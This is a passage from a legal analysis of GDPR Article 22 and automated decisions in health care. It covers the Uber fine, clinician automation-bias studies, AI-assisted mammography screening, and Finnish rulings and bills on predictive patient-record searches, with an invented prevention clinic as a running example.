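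Courts have good reason to be strict about what they accept as meaningful human review. If a nurse could take a decision outside Article 22 by approving a score without assessing it, the patient would have neither a real review beforehand nor a right to demand one afterwards. That patient would be worse off than one whose hospital openly automated the decision and offered the safeguards.

### The Uber fine and the Amsterdam rulings

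The largest sanction so far in this area is a fine of €824,990,000 on the ride-hailing company Uber for automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority announced the fine on 21 August 2026. The Reuters journalist Toby Sterling, who had seen the decision of 17 August, reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

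Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). It suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, permanent removal. Suspended or removed drivers could no longer earn anything through the platform.

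The French data protection authority, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) treats these deactivations as automated decisions because there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands.

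The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making these decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) lists breaches of Articles 13 and 14 as well as Article 22, and explains that drivers could hardly contest a decision if they did not know how Uber had made it. The fine is 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

Uber strongly disagrees and has said it will appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. According to IO+, Uber says that it stopped the practices years ago and that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute decisions.

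The appeal may give little guidance on how to tell a real review from a rubber stamp, although IO+ expects regulators and courts to look to it for that. The authority found that nobody took part at all, while Uber says somebody did take part in the permanent deactivations. Because the two sides disagree mainly about what happened, a court could settle the dispute without deciding how much a reviewer has to do.

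The authority's fine covered temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones, so a controller cannot assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because it can reverse a decision a few days later. A hospital would have a similar problem if its software took patients off a waiting list overnight and a clerk checked the changes in the morning.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already addressed limited human involvement in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed each case. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that the team's role was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, or that any of them had spoken to the drivers.

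On the same day, the court ruled that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to explain its automated deductions from drivers' earnings and its fraud probability scores, because it treated both as automated decisions.

The 2023 Uber ruling is therefore a better guide to the threshold than the much larger fine, because it shows a court examining the substance of a review that had taken place. It also means the controller has to prove its case. A hospital that tells a court its doctors check every score can expect to be asked which doctors do so, what training they have, and what they looked at.

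### Whether clinicians review scores or follow them

Doctors have more expertise than most people who review automated results, which may help them spot a bad score. Experiments on automation bias test this by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong.

In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to diagnose six written cases. Half received sound advice from a language model. The other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The kind of training the Dutch guidance recommends is probably still worthwhile, but flawed advice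 lowered these doctors' scores despite their training.

Rosbach and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, also from 2025, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. If this holds on hospital wards, giving doctors a few more minutes would not be enough to solve the problem.

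In an older experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. The grades were on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

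| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital that tests its reviewers only on cases where the score is correct would miss this difference. The EDPS uses the study to argue that hospitals should show doctors how confident the system is and teach them its limitations.

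Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did little to help clinicians who were using a biased model. They gave 457 American clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without a model, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the same model came with an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. A short list of inputs and weights might work better than an image, because a nurse who reads "smoking not recorded" can check it.

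Nobody's health was at stake in any of the four experiments, and the researchers planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. In Qazi's trial, half of the cases contained planted errors. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Doctors may take more care over real patients, but they may also come to trust a real tool more because it is seldom wrong.

A biased review may still be meaningful in law. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions nearly half the time, so they clearly influenced the results. The argument is much weaker for the inexperienced group, who misread four out of five mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. It would be odd if Article 22 applied to the same software only when a junior doctor was on duty. But a hospital can respond to the difference, for example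 by having senior staff review the cases where mistakes would matter most.

The problem also occurs outside experiments. EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the rating. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, EDPS suggests a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and design its oversight to match.

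The EDPS says it offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. It would go too far as a legal rule, since a doctor may have good reason to rely heavily on an accurate tool. But something close to it already follows from Article 5(2), which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR's principles. It is reasonable to expect the hospital to prove that its reviews are real, because it has the logs and staff rotas and the patient does not.

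Pushing reviewers too hard to disagree is also risky. The Dutch draft discusses algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, and points out that human reviewers have their own biases. A hospital that rewarded its nurses for every override would get more overrides, and some of them would harm patients. The test records described above avoid this problem because they reward the nurse for being right.

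### How Norway's regulator described its hospital tools

Data protection authorities have seldom had to classify a hospital's prediction tool. The Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, has come closest through its regulatory sandbox, where it works with organisations on projects still under development. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

In one of the projects, Ahus, a university hospital near Oslo, was developing an algorithm to predict heart failure. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* calls it a "decision-support tool". The project focused on whether the algorithm might work better for some groups of patients than for others. In another project, the hospital trust Helse Bergen wanted to identify patients at risk of rapid readmission, so that the health service could follow them up better and perhaps prevent another stay.

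Datatilsynet presents both tools as aids to the people who provide care. That fairly describes what the developers intended, but whether a decision is solely automated depends on what clinicians do with the tool. The two tools are also likely to work quite differently. A cardiologist who receives a heart failure prediction can examine the patient and form a view. A list of likely readmissions, like the nurse's list in the invented clinic, can determine which patients the staff think about in the first place.

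In a third Norwegian project, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later. Datatilsynet considered it important for advisers to understand how the model works, so that they can assess a prediction independently whether or not they follow it. The same applies to a doctor using a heart failure score. A hospital that calls a tool "decision support" commits itself to giving its staff what they need to make the decision.

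### When a score decides how many radiologists look

Breast cancer screening is a harder case, because the software can change how much human review a patient gets. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide when one radiologist is enough.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

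Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12% that was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

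The decision whether to call a woman back for more tests is probably not solely automated in this arrangement. At least one radiologist looks at every mammogram first, and has the training to judge it and the power to disagree with the score. The image contains far more information than a number from 1 to 10, so the radiologist does more than check the software's calculation.

Automation bias could still weaken the review. A radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully, and no colleague will check the images after her. The trial is somewhat reassuring because the women in the AI group did at least as well overall. But that result reflects the combined effect of the software, the marks on the images and the extra attention to high scores. A hospital could assess whether radiologists exercise their judgement on low scores by counting the cancers they found in examinations that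 the software had rated as unlikely to show one.

If a woman's mammogram scores 9, the software assigns it to one radiologist instead of two, and no human makes or reviews that choice. A lawyer could argue that this is a solely automated decision. However, the comparison with SCHUFA's scores is not very close, because assigning one reader does not lead to a particular result in almost all cases, and the radiologist remains free to call the woman back. Article 22 also applies only if losing the second reader significantly affects her, which is doubtful when women screened in this way fare no worse on average.

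The legal position would change if a screening programme let the software clear low-scoring mammograms without any reader, because no person would then take part in the decision. Under Article 22, going from one radiologist to none therefore differs from going from two to one, however accurate the software is, even though a manager may see both as the same kind of saving.

### Hundreds of alerts a day

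A doctor on a hospital ward may be present for every decision but have too little time to make it herself. Suppose software recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration throughout the day and sends an alert whenever the score crosses a threshold. The doctor has to confirm or dismiss 300 alerts during a shift. If she has two hours for them, she can spend 24 seconds on each. If she spends five minutes of that time at the bedside of each of the ten patients who worry her most, she has about 14 seconds for each of the other 290 alerts.

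The effect of clicking "confirm" matters. If the alert only asks her to examine the patient, confirming it means that she will do so and then decide what follows. But if the hospital has set up the system so that confirming moves the patient to a different ward or cancels a planned discharge, those 14 seconds are the only human involvement. The doctor has the authority, the training and access to the record, but no time to open it. Under the Working Party's test, this comes close to routinely applying a profile without any actual influence on the result.

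The hospital's doctors probably dismiss many alerts, but that would not show that they exercise independent judgement. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts, which warn doctors about problems such as dangerous combinations of medicines, and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. An override rate of 90% in a monitoring report could just as well come from a doctor who dismisses everything by reflex, and she is no more reviewing the alerts than a colleague who confirms everything.

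The hospital would learn more by checking whether the doctor's response depends on the patient. It could sample 50 alerts and ask a second doctor to assess each patient from the record, with enough time and without knowing what the first doctor did. If the first doctor confirmed the alerts that her colleague thought justified and dismissed most of the rest, her clicks reflect a judgement, however quick. If the two doctors' answers are unrelated, the hospital should treat the process as automated. The hospital can also use the system's log to see how long the first doctor took to respond to each alert.

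Better design may help more than better monitoring. Software that recalculates a score every few minutes will often send repeated alerts about the same person. If the 300 alerts concern 40 patients, the hospital can group them by patient. The doctor then has three minutes per patient in the same two hours, enough to read the recent entries in each record and decide whom to visit. The hospital could also save time by raising the threshold, but the doctor would then receive no alert for some patients who now trigger one, so she could not overrule their scores.

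## Significant effects, and the patients a score does not select

If a patient's score never triggers an alert or puts them on a nurse's list, no human reviews their case. Article 22 still applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and all the patient has lost is an offer they didn't know about. The most direct material on this problem comes from Finland, where the supervisory authority has considered software that searches patient records for people at risk, and the government has since drafted two bills that raise the same question.

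### How serious an effect must be

A legal effect changes a person's rights or duties. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines give a cancelled contract and a refused housing benefit as examples. A prevention clinic does not change a patient's rights by failing to send an invitation letter, unless national law entitles the patient to an invitation. The patient at 16.8% therefore has to show a "similarly significant" effect instead.

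A similarly significant effect is one that changes a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices and is comparable in weight to a legal effect. The GDPR introduced this comparison by adding "similarly" to the wording of the 1995 directive, which covered decisions that "significantly" affect a person. According to the guidelines, the effect must be great or important enough to deserve attention. One sign of this is a long-lasting or permanent effect. At the extreme, the effect excludes people or discriminates against them.

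The guidelines describe the threshold for a significant effect as hard to define precisely, but they list examples, including decisions that affect access to health services and decisions about credit, jobs and university places.

The health care example in the guidelines is too broad to apply literally, because even booking software affects access to health services when it gives one patient an appointment at 10:00 and another at 10:15. Software that refuses a patient an operation clearly has a significant effect. Failing to invite a patient to a check-up falls somewhere in between. A useful comparison is targeted advertising, which according to the guidelines usually has no significant effect but can have one, for instance if the advertiser exploits a weakness it knows the person has. An invitation to a check-up resembles an advertisement in that the patient hasn't asked for it, but a patient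 can lose far more by missing a check-up than by missing an advertisement.

### Finland's two warnings

Under Article 36, a controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing data if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. Finland's Deputy Data Protection Ombudsman answered two requests for consultation, numbered 6482/186/2020 and 3895/83/22. Both concerned a tool that searched patient records for people with health risks or unmet care needs. A health professional would look more closely at the patients the tool selected, but nobody would review the others.

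The Deputy Ombudsman warned the controllers that their plans would probably infringe the GDPR because they had not recognised that using the tool could involve Article 22 decisions. The Deputy Ombudsman was concerned about the patients the tool did not select.

The Ombudsman's office explained these rulings in a statement of 23 June 2025 (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi terveydenhuoltolain ja asiakastietolain muuttamisesta*, 2025). On the information it had, the authority could not rule out that Article 22 decisions would arise for unselected patients. It did not find that they would arise with every use of the tool or for every health risk. The controllers had described the possible uses in broad terms, and the effects on patients depended largely on the details of the procedure.

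Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman oversees the legality of what public authorities do. The Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia) describes the rulings in stronger terms in *Hallituksen esitysluonnos laiksi terveydenhuoltolain 51 §:n muuttamisesta (digitaalinen hoidon tarpeen arvio)* (2026). It says the effects on patients who were not selected would have been so significant that automated decisions could probably arise. The data protection office's version is safer to rely on because that office is explaining its own rulings.

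Even in the cautious version, a warning of probable infringement is in some tension with a finding that automated decisions could not be ruled out. One explanation is that the controllers had not considered Article 22. If any unselected patient suffered a significant effect, the controllers would have had no exception to rely on and no safeguards in place.

The rulings did not ban the tool, although people in the sector told the ministry that they had prevented its use. It is easy to see how that impression arose, because a hospital's lawyers will not treat an official warning of probable infringement as permission to go ahead. Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto asked the ministry to correct this in its next draft, and listed three ways to use such a tool lawfully:

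- The controller can involve people more, so that the process is no longer solely automated.
- It can ask patients for their consent, which would also fit the Finnish principle that patients and professionals agree on care together.
- It can design the whole procedure so that the effects on patients do not become significant.

The last of these is the most interesting for a prevention clinic because it doesn't require a nurse for every record or a form from every patient, but it is also the hardest to be sure of. According to the office, the effects depend on which health problems the controller looks for and how, how it informs patients, and what happens after the tool identifies someone or fails to. The same software could search for people overdue for a tetanus booster or for signs of untreated heart failure, but the consequences for the patients it misses would differ.

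The office also pointed out that the effects might not be significant at first, but would become more likely to be so if services later relied more heavily on automated analysis. A clinic that assesses its programme only once, as a small pilot, may therefore assess it correctly at the time but be in breach of the law three years later.

### The bill on preventive care

The rulings became a political issue when Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health drafted a bill on preventive care. The 2025 draft would let wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that run public health care, use their patient records to choose target groups for health checks and screening, follow up treatment, and identify health problems early. The ministry said that none of these tasks would involve Article 22 decisions.

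Finland's Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto) supported the aims of the bill but found this conclusion legally unsound, because the ministry did not have enough information to reach it. Whether an Article 22 decision arises depends on the circumstances of each activity, and nobody writing the explanatory notes to a bill could foresee them all. The draft also described the benefits of prediction at length but the risks only briefly.

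The office then pointed out that, because the draft did not authorise automated decisions, the counties would have to ensure that purely automated processing did not significantly affect any patient who had not consented. The ministry may not have intended this. The office thought the counties could probably manage it for all the tasks with careful planning. But it asked the ministry to consider whether the bill, which aimed to shift the emphasis of health care towards prediction, could achieve its goals if predictions alone could not significantly affect those patients.

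The office also wanted patients to know which health problems a county was searching for and what would happen after a match. A patient who does not want to be contacted about certain problems should be able to stop the search of their records as well as the letters.

The Finnish government then submitted the bill to Parliament as proposal HE 159/2025, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi terveydenhuoltolain sekä sosiaali- ja terveydenhuollon asiakastietojen käsittelystä*. It sets out the counties' preventive tasks in more detail and changes the rules on access to patient data to match. By then the government no longer maintained that Article 22 was irrelevant. According to Tuomas Pöysti's *Lausunto ehdotuksesta terveydenhuoltolain muutokseksi digitaalisen hoidon tarpeen arvioinnin käyttöönottamiseksi* (2026), a legal opinion written for a care providers' association, the proposal leaves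 open whether the article is relevant.

Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee took expert evidence on the proposal in February 2026 and has given its opinion (4/2026). Pöysti reads the opinion as a gentle hint that the committee had not needed to see the proposal. The proposal changes little for unselected patients. Because it leaves Article 22 open, it does not clearly authorise automated decisions, so a county that searches its records still has to judge the effects for itself, guided mainly by the two warnings.

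### The draft on assessing the need for care

A year after denying that preventive searches involved Article 22 decisions, the ministry took the opposite approach to another use of software. Section 51 of the Health Care Act entitles people who contact primary care to an individual assessment of whether they need care and how urgently, which a health professional must currently make. The draft amendment, Suomen hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi terveydenhuoltolain 51 §:n muuttamisesta*, would let a county leave the assessment to software approved as a medical device. Patients would enter their symptoms, and the software would direct them to a service or give them self-care advice.

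The draft expressly treats the assessment as an Article 22 decision. The Finnish government gives several reasons for considering its effects significant enough. People have a legal right to the assessment, and the result affects how soon they are entitled to care, because Finland sets maximum waiting times. It also determines whether the county has to provide treatment or tests at all. If no human takes part, the software directly affects the patient's access to a public service, which is the example given in the European guidelines.

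The government does not claim to be certain that the assessment significantly affects patients. It notes that no contract depends on the assessment, unlike SCHUFA's score, and that patients can always ask for a new assessment by a person. It also rejects the idea that everything in health care has significant effects. But it considers the effects on patients' rights important enough to need a clear legal basis.

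The draft would require patients' explicit consent to the automated assessment and would always give them the right to a professional's assessment instead. The county would have to check the software's quality before using it, monitor it afterwards, name someone responsible for this, and publish an understandable description of how it works.

The Office of the Parliamentary Ombudsman of Finland considered the consent and the right to a professional essential, but it objected to the ministry's description of these assessments as routine. They are demanding work that requires training and experience, and Finland raised the qualifications for making them in 2023. If mistakes in an assessment can endanger patients and send them to the wrong service, it is hard to argue that its effects on them are not significant.

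The Parliamentary Ombudsman's office also found the draft too vague about what the software must do. The software would have to be suitable for Finnish health care and rest on medically acceptable criteria. The ministry did not explain what "suitable" meant, or make clear whether the medical criteria include Finland's national treatment guidelines. The office also could not tell which official would be liable if an error in the system's data sent a patient to the wrong place.

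The consultation on the draft ran from 4 May to 15 June 2026. In Finland, a ministry revises its draft after the consultation, and the government then decides whether to submit it to Parliament. Any proposal that Parliament has not dealt with before the April 2027 election will lapse. Until an amendment takes effect, a professional must still make the assessment.

### Pöysti's objections

Pöysti's opinion, dated 15 June 2026, is the most detailed argument that Finland is reading Article 22 too broadly. He wrote it at the law firm Geradin Partners, on commission from the association Hyvinvointiala Hali. The association has an interest in the answer because automation could save care providers a good deal of staff time, but the arguments deserve a reply on their merits.

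Pöysti supports a law that gives automation a clear basis, but he disputes the claim that every automated assessment of the need for care is an Article 22 decision, which he considers unclear at best. In his view, the assessment does not determine anyone's rights or duties, and it is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment decision. It can affect access to public health care in practice, but patients can still contact the service in another way and have a person assess them. He therefore considers its effects different from those of the credit score in the SCHUFA case.

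He also warns that Finland would restrict automation more than the GDPR requires if it adopted a wider definition than the rest of the EU. He points to another Finnish proposal, under which automated advice from public authorities counts as an automated decision only in some situations. He thinks well-designed software can assess patients as well as a professional, and sometimes better, which frees staff for the patients who need them.

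Parts of this argument are weaker than others. SCHUFA's score was not a decision about a loan either, but the Court of Justice looked at what banks did with it. By the same reasoning, the fact that an assessment is not a treatment decision matters less than how often patients who are told to look after themselves get any treatment. Pöysti himself cites the passage in the European guidelines about access to health services. The benefits of automation are a reason to authorise it by law, but they do not change how significant its effects are.

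His strongest point is that the patient can ask to speak to a person. A controller cannot take an automated decision outside Article 22 merely by offering human review later, but an effect that the patient can reverse with a phone call is smaller than one that lasts for years. If the software gives unhelpful advice and the patient speaks to a nurse an hour later, the effect is an hour's delay.

This works because the patient started the process and has seen the result. It works much less well for someone whose records a county has searched without their noticing. Pöysti describes the situation in the two Finnish rulings as similar to an assessment of the need for care, and he stresses that the rulings distinguish searches that have significant effects from those that do not. But unlike an unselected patient, a patient who uses the section 51 software knows that there is an answer to dispute.

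Pöysti accepts that the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly and that a cautious legislator might want to meet the requirements of Article 22 anyway. In practice, he and the ministry therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both want a law, but they differ on how much of the automation needs one under Article 22.

### Can a missing invitation be a decision?

The invented clinic could reply that it made no decision about the patient at 16.8%, since it did nothing and the patient had no right to an invitation. The claim that it did nothing is weak. The software has to score everybody to find out who is at or above 20%, and this patient's score is the reason they got no letter. Someone who has never registered with the clinic gets no letter either, but the clinic has not processed any data about them.

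Article 22 can apply even if the clinic issued no formal decision. Finland's Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman (Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto) notes that public bodies can make Article 22 decisions in their practical work without issuing a formal one. The legal scholar Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, whom the Finnish government (Suomen hallitus) cites in the section 51 draft, has suggested that the Finnish word for "act" or "activity" would describe what Article 22 calls a decision more accurately.

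The lack of an entitlement is a better argument, but it is not conclusive. Nobody is entitled to a loan or a job interview, yet recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment as examples of significant effects. If only people with a legal right to something could rely on Article 22, the words "similarly significantly affects" would add very little to "legal effects". An entitlement does make it easier to argue that Article 22 applies, as in the section 51 draft.

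Not offering a patient a place on the clinic's programme still differs from refusing a loan, because the patient never asked for a place, while the loan applicant made a request and may have made plans that depend on it. One could therefore argue that the patient is no worse off than if the clinic had never set up the programme, and so has not been affected at all.

That argument would also mean that refusing a loan has no significant effect, because the refused applicant is no worse off than if the bank had never offered loans. It is more useful to compare the two results the software could have given. If invited, the patient would have had a check-up and perhaps treatment; without the invitation, they may have neither. Whether the effect is significant then depends on how large that difference is.

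### What the patient at 16.8% loses

Suppose that a check-up would lead to treatment that reduces this patient's ten-year risk by a quarter, from 16.8% to 12.6%, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. Among 24 such patients who would otherwise go untreated, treatment would prevent a heart attack or stroke in about one over that period. Missing that treatment seems at least as significant as being refused a loan.

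The result depends on the patient. The table applies the same invented treatment effect to three people who get no letter.

| Patient | True risk | Reduction lost | Patients untreated for each extra heart attack or stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 200 |
| The 60-year-old, non-smoker | 16.8% | 4.2 points | 24 |
| The 60-year-old, if a smoker | 28.9% | 7.2 points | 14 |

The clinic treats all three the same way, but only the last two have a strong claim that the effect on them is significant. Article 22 refers to the effect on the individual, so it could in principle cover some people below the threshold and not others. A clinic can hardly apply it patient by patient, because it would have to know each patient's true risk, including whatever is missing from the record. If it finds that some unselected patients stand to lose a great deal, it would be sensible to treat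 the whole selection as covered.

The loss may also last for years. If the clinic recalculates the scores every year and the patient's blood pressure stays the same, only age changes the result, adding 0.05 to the log-odds each year. The patient's score is 19.8% at 64 and 20.6% at 65, so the first letter arrives five years late. A lower threshold for people whose scores are rising would shorten the wait, as would a new blood pressure reading.

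### Whether ordinary care stays open

All of this assumes that the patient would otherwise go untreated. A person with diabetes may well see a doctor every year. If that doctor notices the raised blood pressure and starts the same treatment, the missing letter delays treatment at most. With the risk spread evenly over the ten years, a one-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk, compared with 4.2 if the patient is never treated.

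A clinic that wants to keep the effects of its score small should make sure that patients the score does not select can still get ordinary care. But access on request is not enough, because raised blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and a patient who feels well has no particular reason to book an appointment. Prevention programmes exist because many people at risk do not come on their own. If a clinic tells its funders that the letters save lives, it will find it hard to argue to the supervisory authority that it makes no difference who gets one.

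To find out which is closer to the truth, the clinic could take 200 patients who scored between 15% and 20% last year and count how many have since had their blood pressure checked and, where necessary, treated. If 180 have, ordinary care is reaching most of these patients and missing a letter has little effect. If only 40 have, the clinic has evidence that its threshold determines who gets care.

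The programme itself can also make ordinary care harder to get. Suppose the clinic has 100 appointments a week and 80 people ring for one each week, so everybody gets an appointment. The clinic then reserves 60 appointments for people with letters, which leaves 40 for the 80 who ring. The queue grows by 40 people a week. After ten weeks it contains 400 people, and a new caller waits about ten weeks. The 60-year-old is now worse off than before the programme began, even though the clinic has not refused anyone.

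The same score can therefore have minor effects in a well-resourced clinic and significant effects in an overstretched one. This fits the Finnish authority's warning that the effects may increase as services depend more on automated analysis. A clinic could limit the problem by funding the new appointments separately or by reserving fewer of them. It should also track how long people without a letter wait.

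Not receiving a letter may also mislead a patient. If the clinic has announced in the local newspaper that it will write to everybody at high risk, a patient who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that all is well. They might then put off seeing a doctor about chest pain, or feel less urgency about stopping smoking. The score would have changed their behaviour because of an empty field in the record, and a change in behaviour is one of the things that can make an effect significant.

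Keeping the programme quiet would prevent this false reassurance, but patients could not object to the search or ask what it had found, and the clinic would risk breaching its duties to inform them. The clinic would do better to announce the programme and explain what it means not to receive a letter: "If you do not hear from us, you may still be at risk. We may not know whether you smoke. You can book a check-up without a letter." This notice would cost very little and would give people who read it a real opportunity to seek ordinary care, though the clinic should not assume that everyone will read it.

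For the 60-year-old, the answer therefore depends on facts outside the score. If a doctor already sees the patient every year and appointments are easy to get, the missing letter probably has no similarly significant effect. If the patient has no regular doctor and the clinic has reserved most of its appointments for people with letters, the effect probably is similarly significant. No court has yet decided such a case, and the Finnish rulings do not bind supervisory authorities in other countries.

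### Age limits in screening programmes

If the Finnish reasoning applies to everyone software leaves out, it seems to apply to ordinary screening too. Suppose a breast cancer programme invites all women aged 50 to 69. Software reads the dates of birth and sends the letters, and no staff member considers whether a particular woman of 49 should get one. She may lose as much by missing a mammogram as the clinic's patient does by missing a check-up.

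Article 22 covers other automated processing as well as profiling, so an age limit can fall under it without involving any profiling. Human choice of the limit does not exempt it, because people also chose the clinic's 20% threshold. On a literal reading, the software makes a solely automated decision about the woman of 49, and the only question left is how much it affects her.

There are better reasons for treating the two programmes differently. Article 22 is about individual decisions, and the health authority arguably made the real decision when it set the age range for everyone. The software then only looks up who falls within it. To apply the clinic's threshold, the software first has to estimate something about each patient that nobody knew before. That estimate can be wrong in ways that a date of birth rarely is. The woman of 49 can see from the published rule why she got no letter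 and when she will get one, whereas the patient at 16.8% cannot tell that the record contains nothing about smoking.

The Finnish material gives this distinction some support. The 2025 draft on preventive care covered both choosing target groups for screening and identifying health problems early. Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto wanted a case-by-case assessment of both, but singled out early identification as the task that most needed a careful look at the effects on patients. Exempting screening completely would still be hard to justify, because a programme that used a risk score to decide which 49-year-old women to invite would raise the same questions as the clinic's.

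Even if a court applied Article 22 to age limits, most screening programmes could probably continue. Many countries set the age range in law, and a law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. Age is also not special category data, so a programme that selects people only by date of birth, unlike the clinic's, does not have to meet the additional restrictions of Article 22(4).

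## When automated decisions based on health data are allowed

If the invented clinic's letters are solely automated decisions with significant effects, the clinic needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) and must also satisfy Article 22(4), because its score uses health data. A screening programme that selects people only by date of birth would need only the exception.

The conditions for allowing automated decisions based on health data differ between private clinics, whose patients are paying customers, and public health authorities, which usually have no contract with the people they serve.

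### Decisions necessary for a contract

Suppose the clinic is private and, for an annual fee, calculates each member's risk once a year and invites everyone at or above 20%. The clinic has a contract with each member, so it can try to rely on Article 22(2)(a), which covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract.

The Article 29 Working Party reads "necessary" strictly. An automated decision is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by effective means that intrude less on privacy. The Working Party does accept that the volume of data can make routine human review impractical, which helped the Austrian energy company with its 6,000 applications a month. The clinic has a weaker case. If it has 2,000 members and a nurse needs six minutes for each record, the yearly review takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. Automating the decision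 would save the clinic money, but it could perform the contract without doing so.

A clinic that promised to recalculate every member's risk each night from a home blood pressure monitor could argue more convincingly that no nurse could keep up, but this would only show that it needs a computer for the calculation. On most nights very few members' scores would cross the threshold, so a nurse could still make the decision for those whose scores did or came close.

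A public health authority can seldom use this exception at all. Its patients generally receive care because a statute entitles them to it.

### What an authorising law must contain

Under Article 22(2)(b), a controller may take automated decisions if EU or national law authorises them. Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law, such as those used to monitor fraud and tax evasion. A statute that only gives a health authority the task of preventing illness is therefore probably too general to authorise them.

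The law must also lay down suitable measures to protect people, but Article 22 does not list them. The three rights in Article 22(3), including human intervention, apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. A government could therefore argue that its legislation may leave out human review.

The Court of Justice rejected that reading in the SCHUFA case. Drawing on recital 71, it held that the measures in an authorising law must include at least those three rights. The law must also oblige the controller to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, reduce the risk of errors and correct them, keep the data secure, and prevent discrimination. The law cannot exempt the controller from the principles in Article 5 or the need for a legal basis under Article 6.

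To show that its statistics are appropriate, a public authority using the invented score would have to compare the score's predictions with what later happens to patients. Of 1,000 untreated people with a predicted risk of about 20%, roughly 200 should have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. If only 120 do, the authority is offering appointments based on a score that overestimates this group's risk.

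The blank smoking field is an error that the authority could correct by asking patients before it applies the threshold. It could also cause discrimination. If the field is blank for 10% of patients in general but for 30% of those who need an interpreter, and both groups smoke equally often, the formula will underestimate risk three times as often for patients who need an interpreter.

The three personal rights are harder to provide, because they help only people who know about the decision. A law on automated invitations should therefore require the authority to tell everyone that it will score them, including people who will never get a letter.

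### Whether a patient's consent is free

The third exception is explicit consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and explicit consent also requires an express statement, such as a signed form. A patient who ignores a letter has not consented. A patient who agrees to a blood pressure measurement has not, by doing so, agreed that software may use the reading to decide who gets an appointment.

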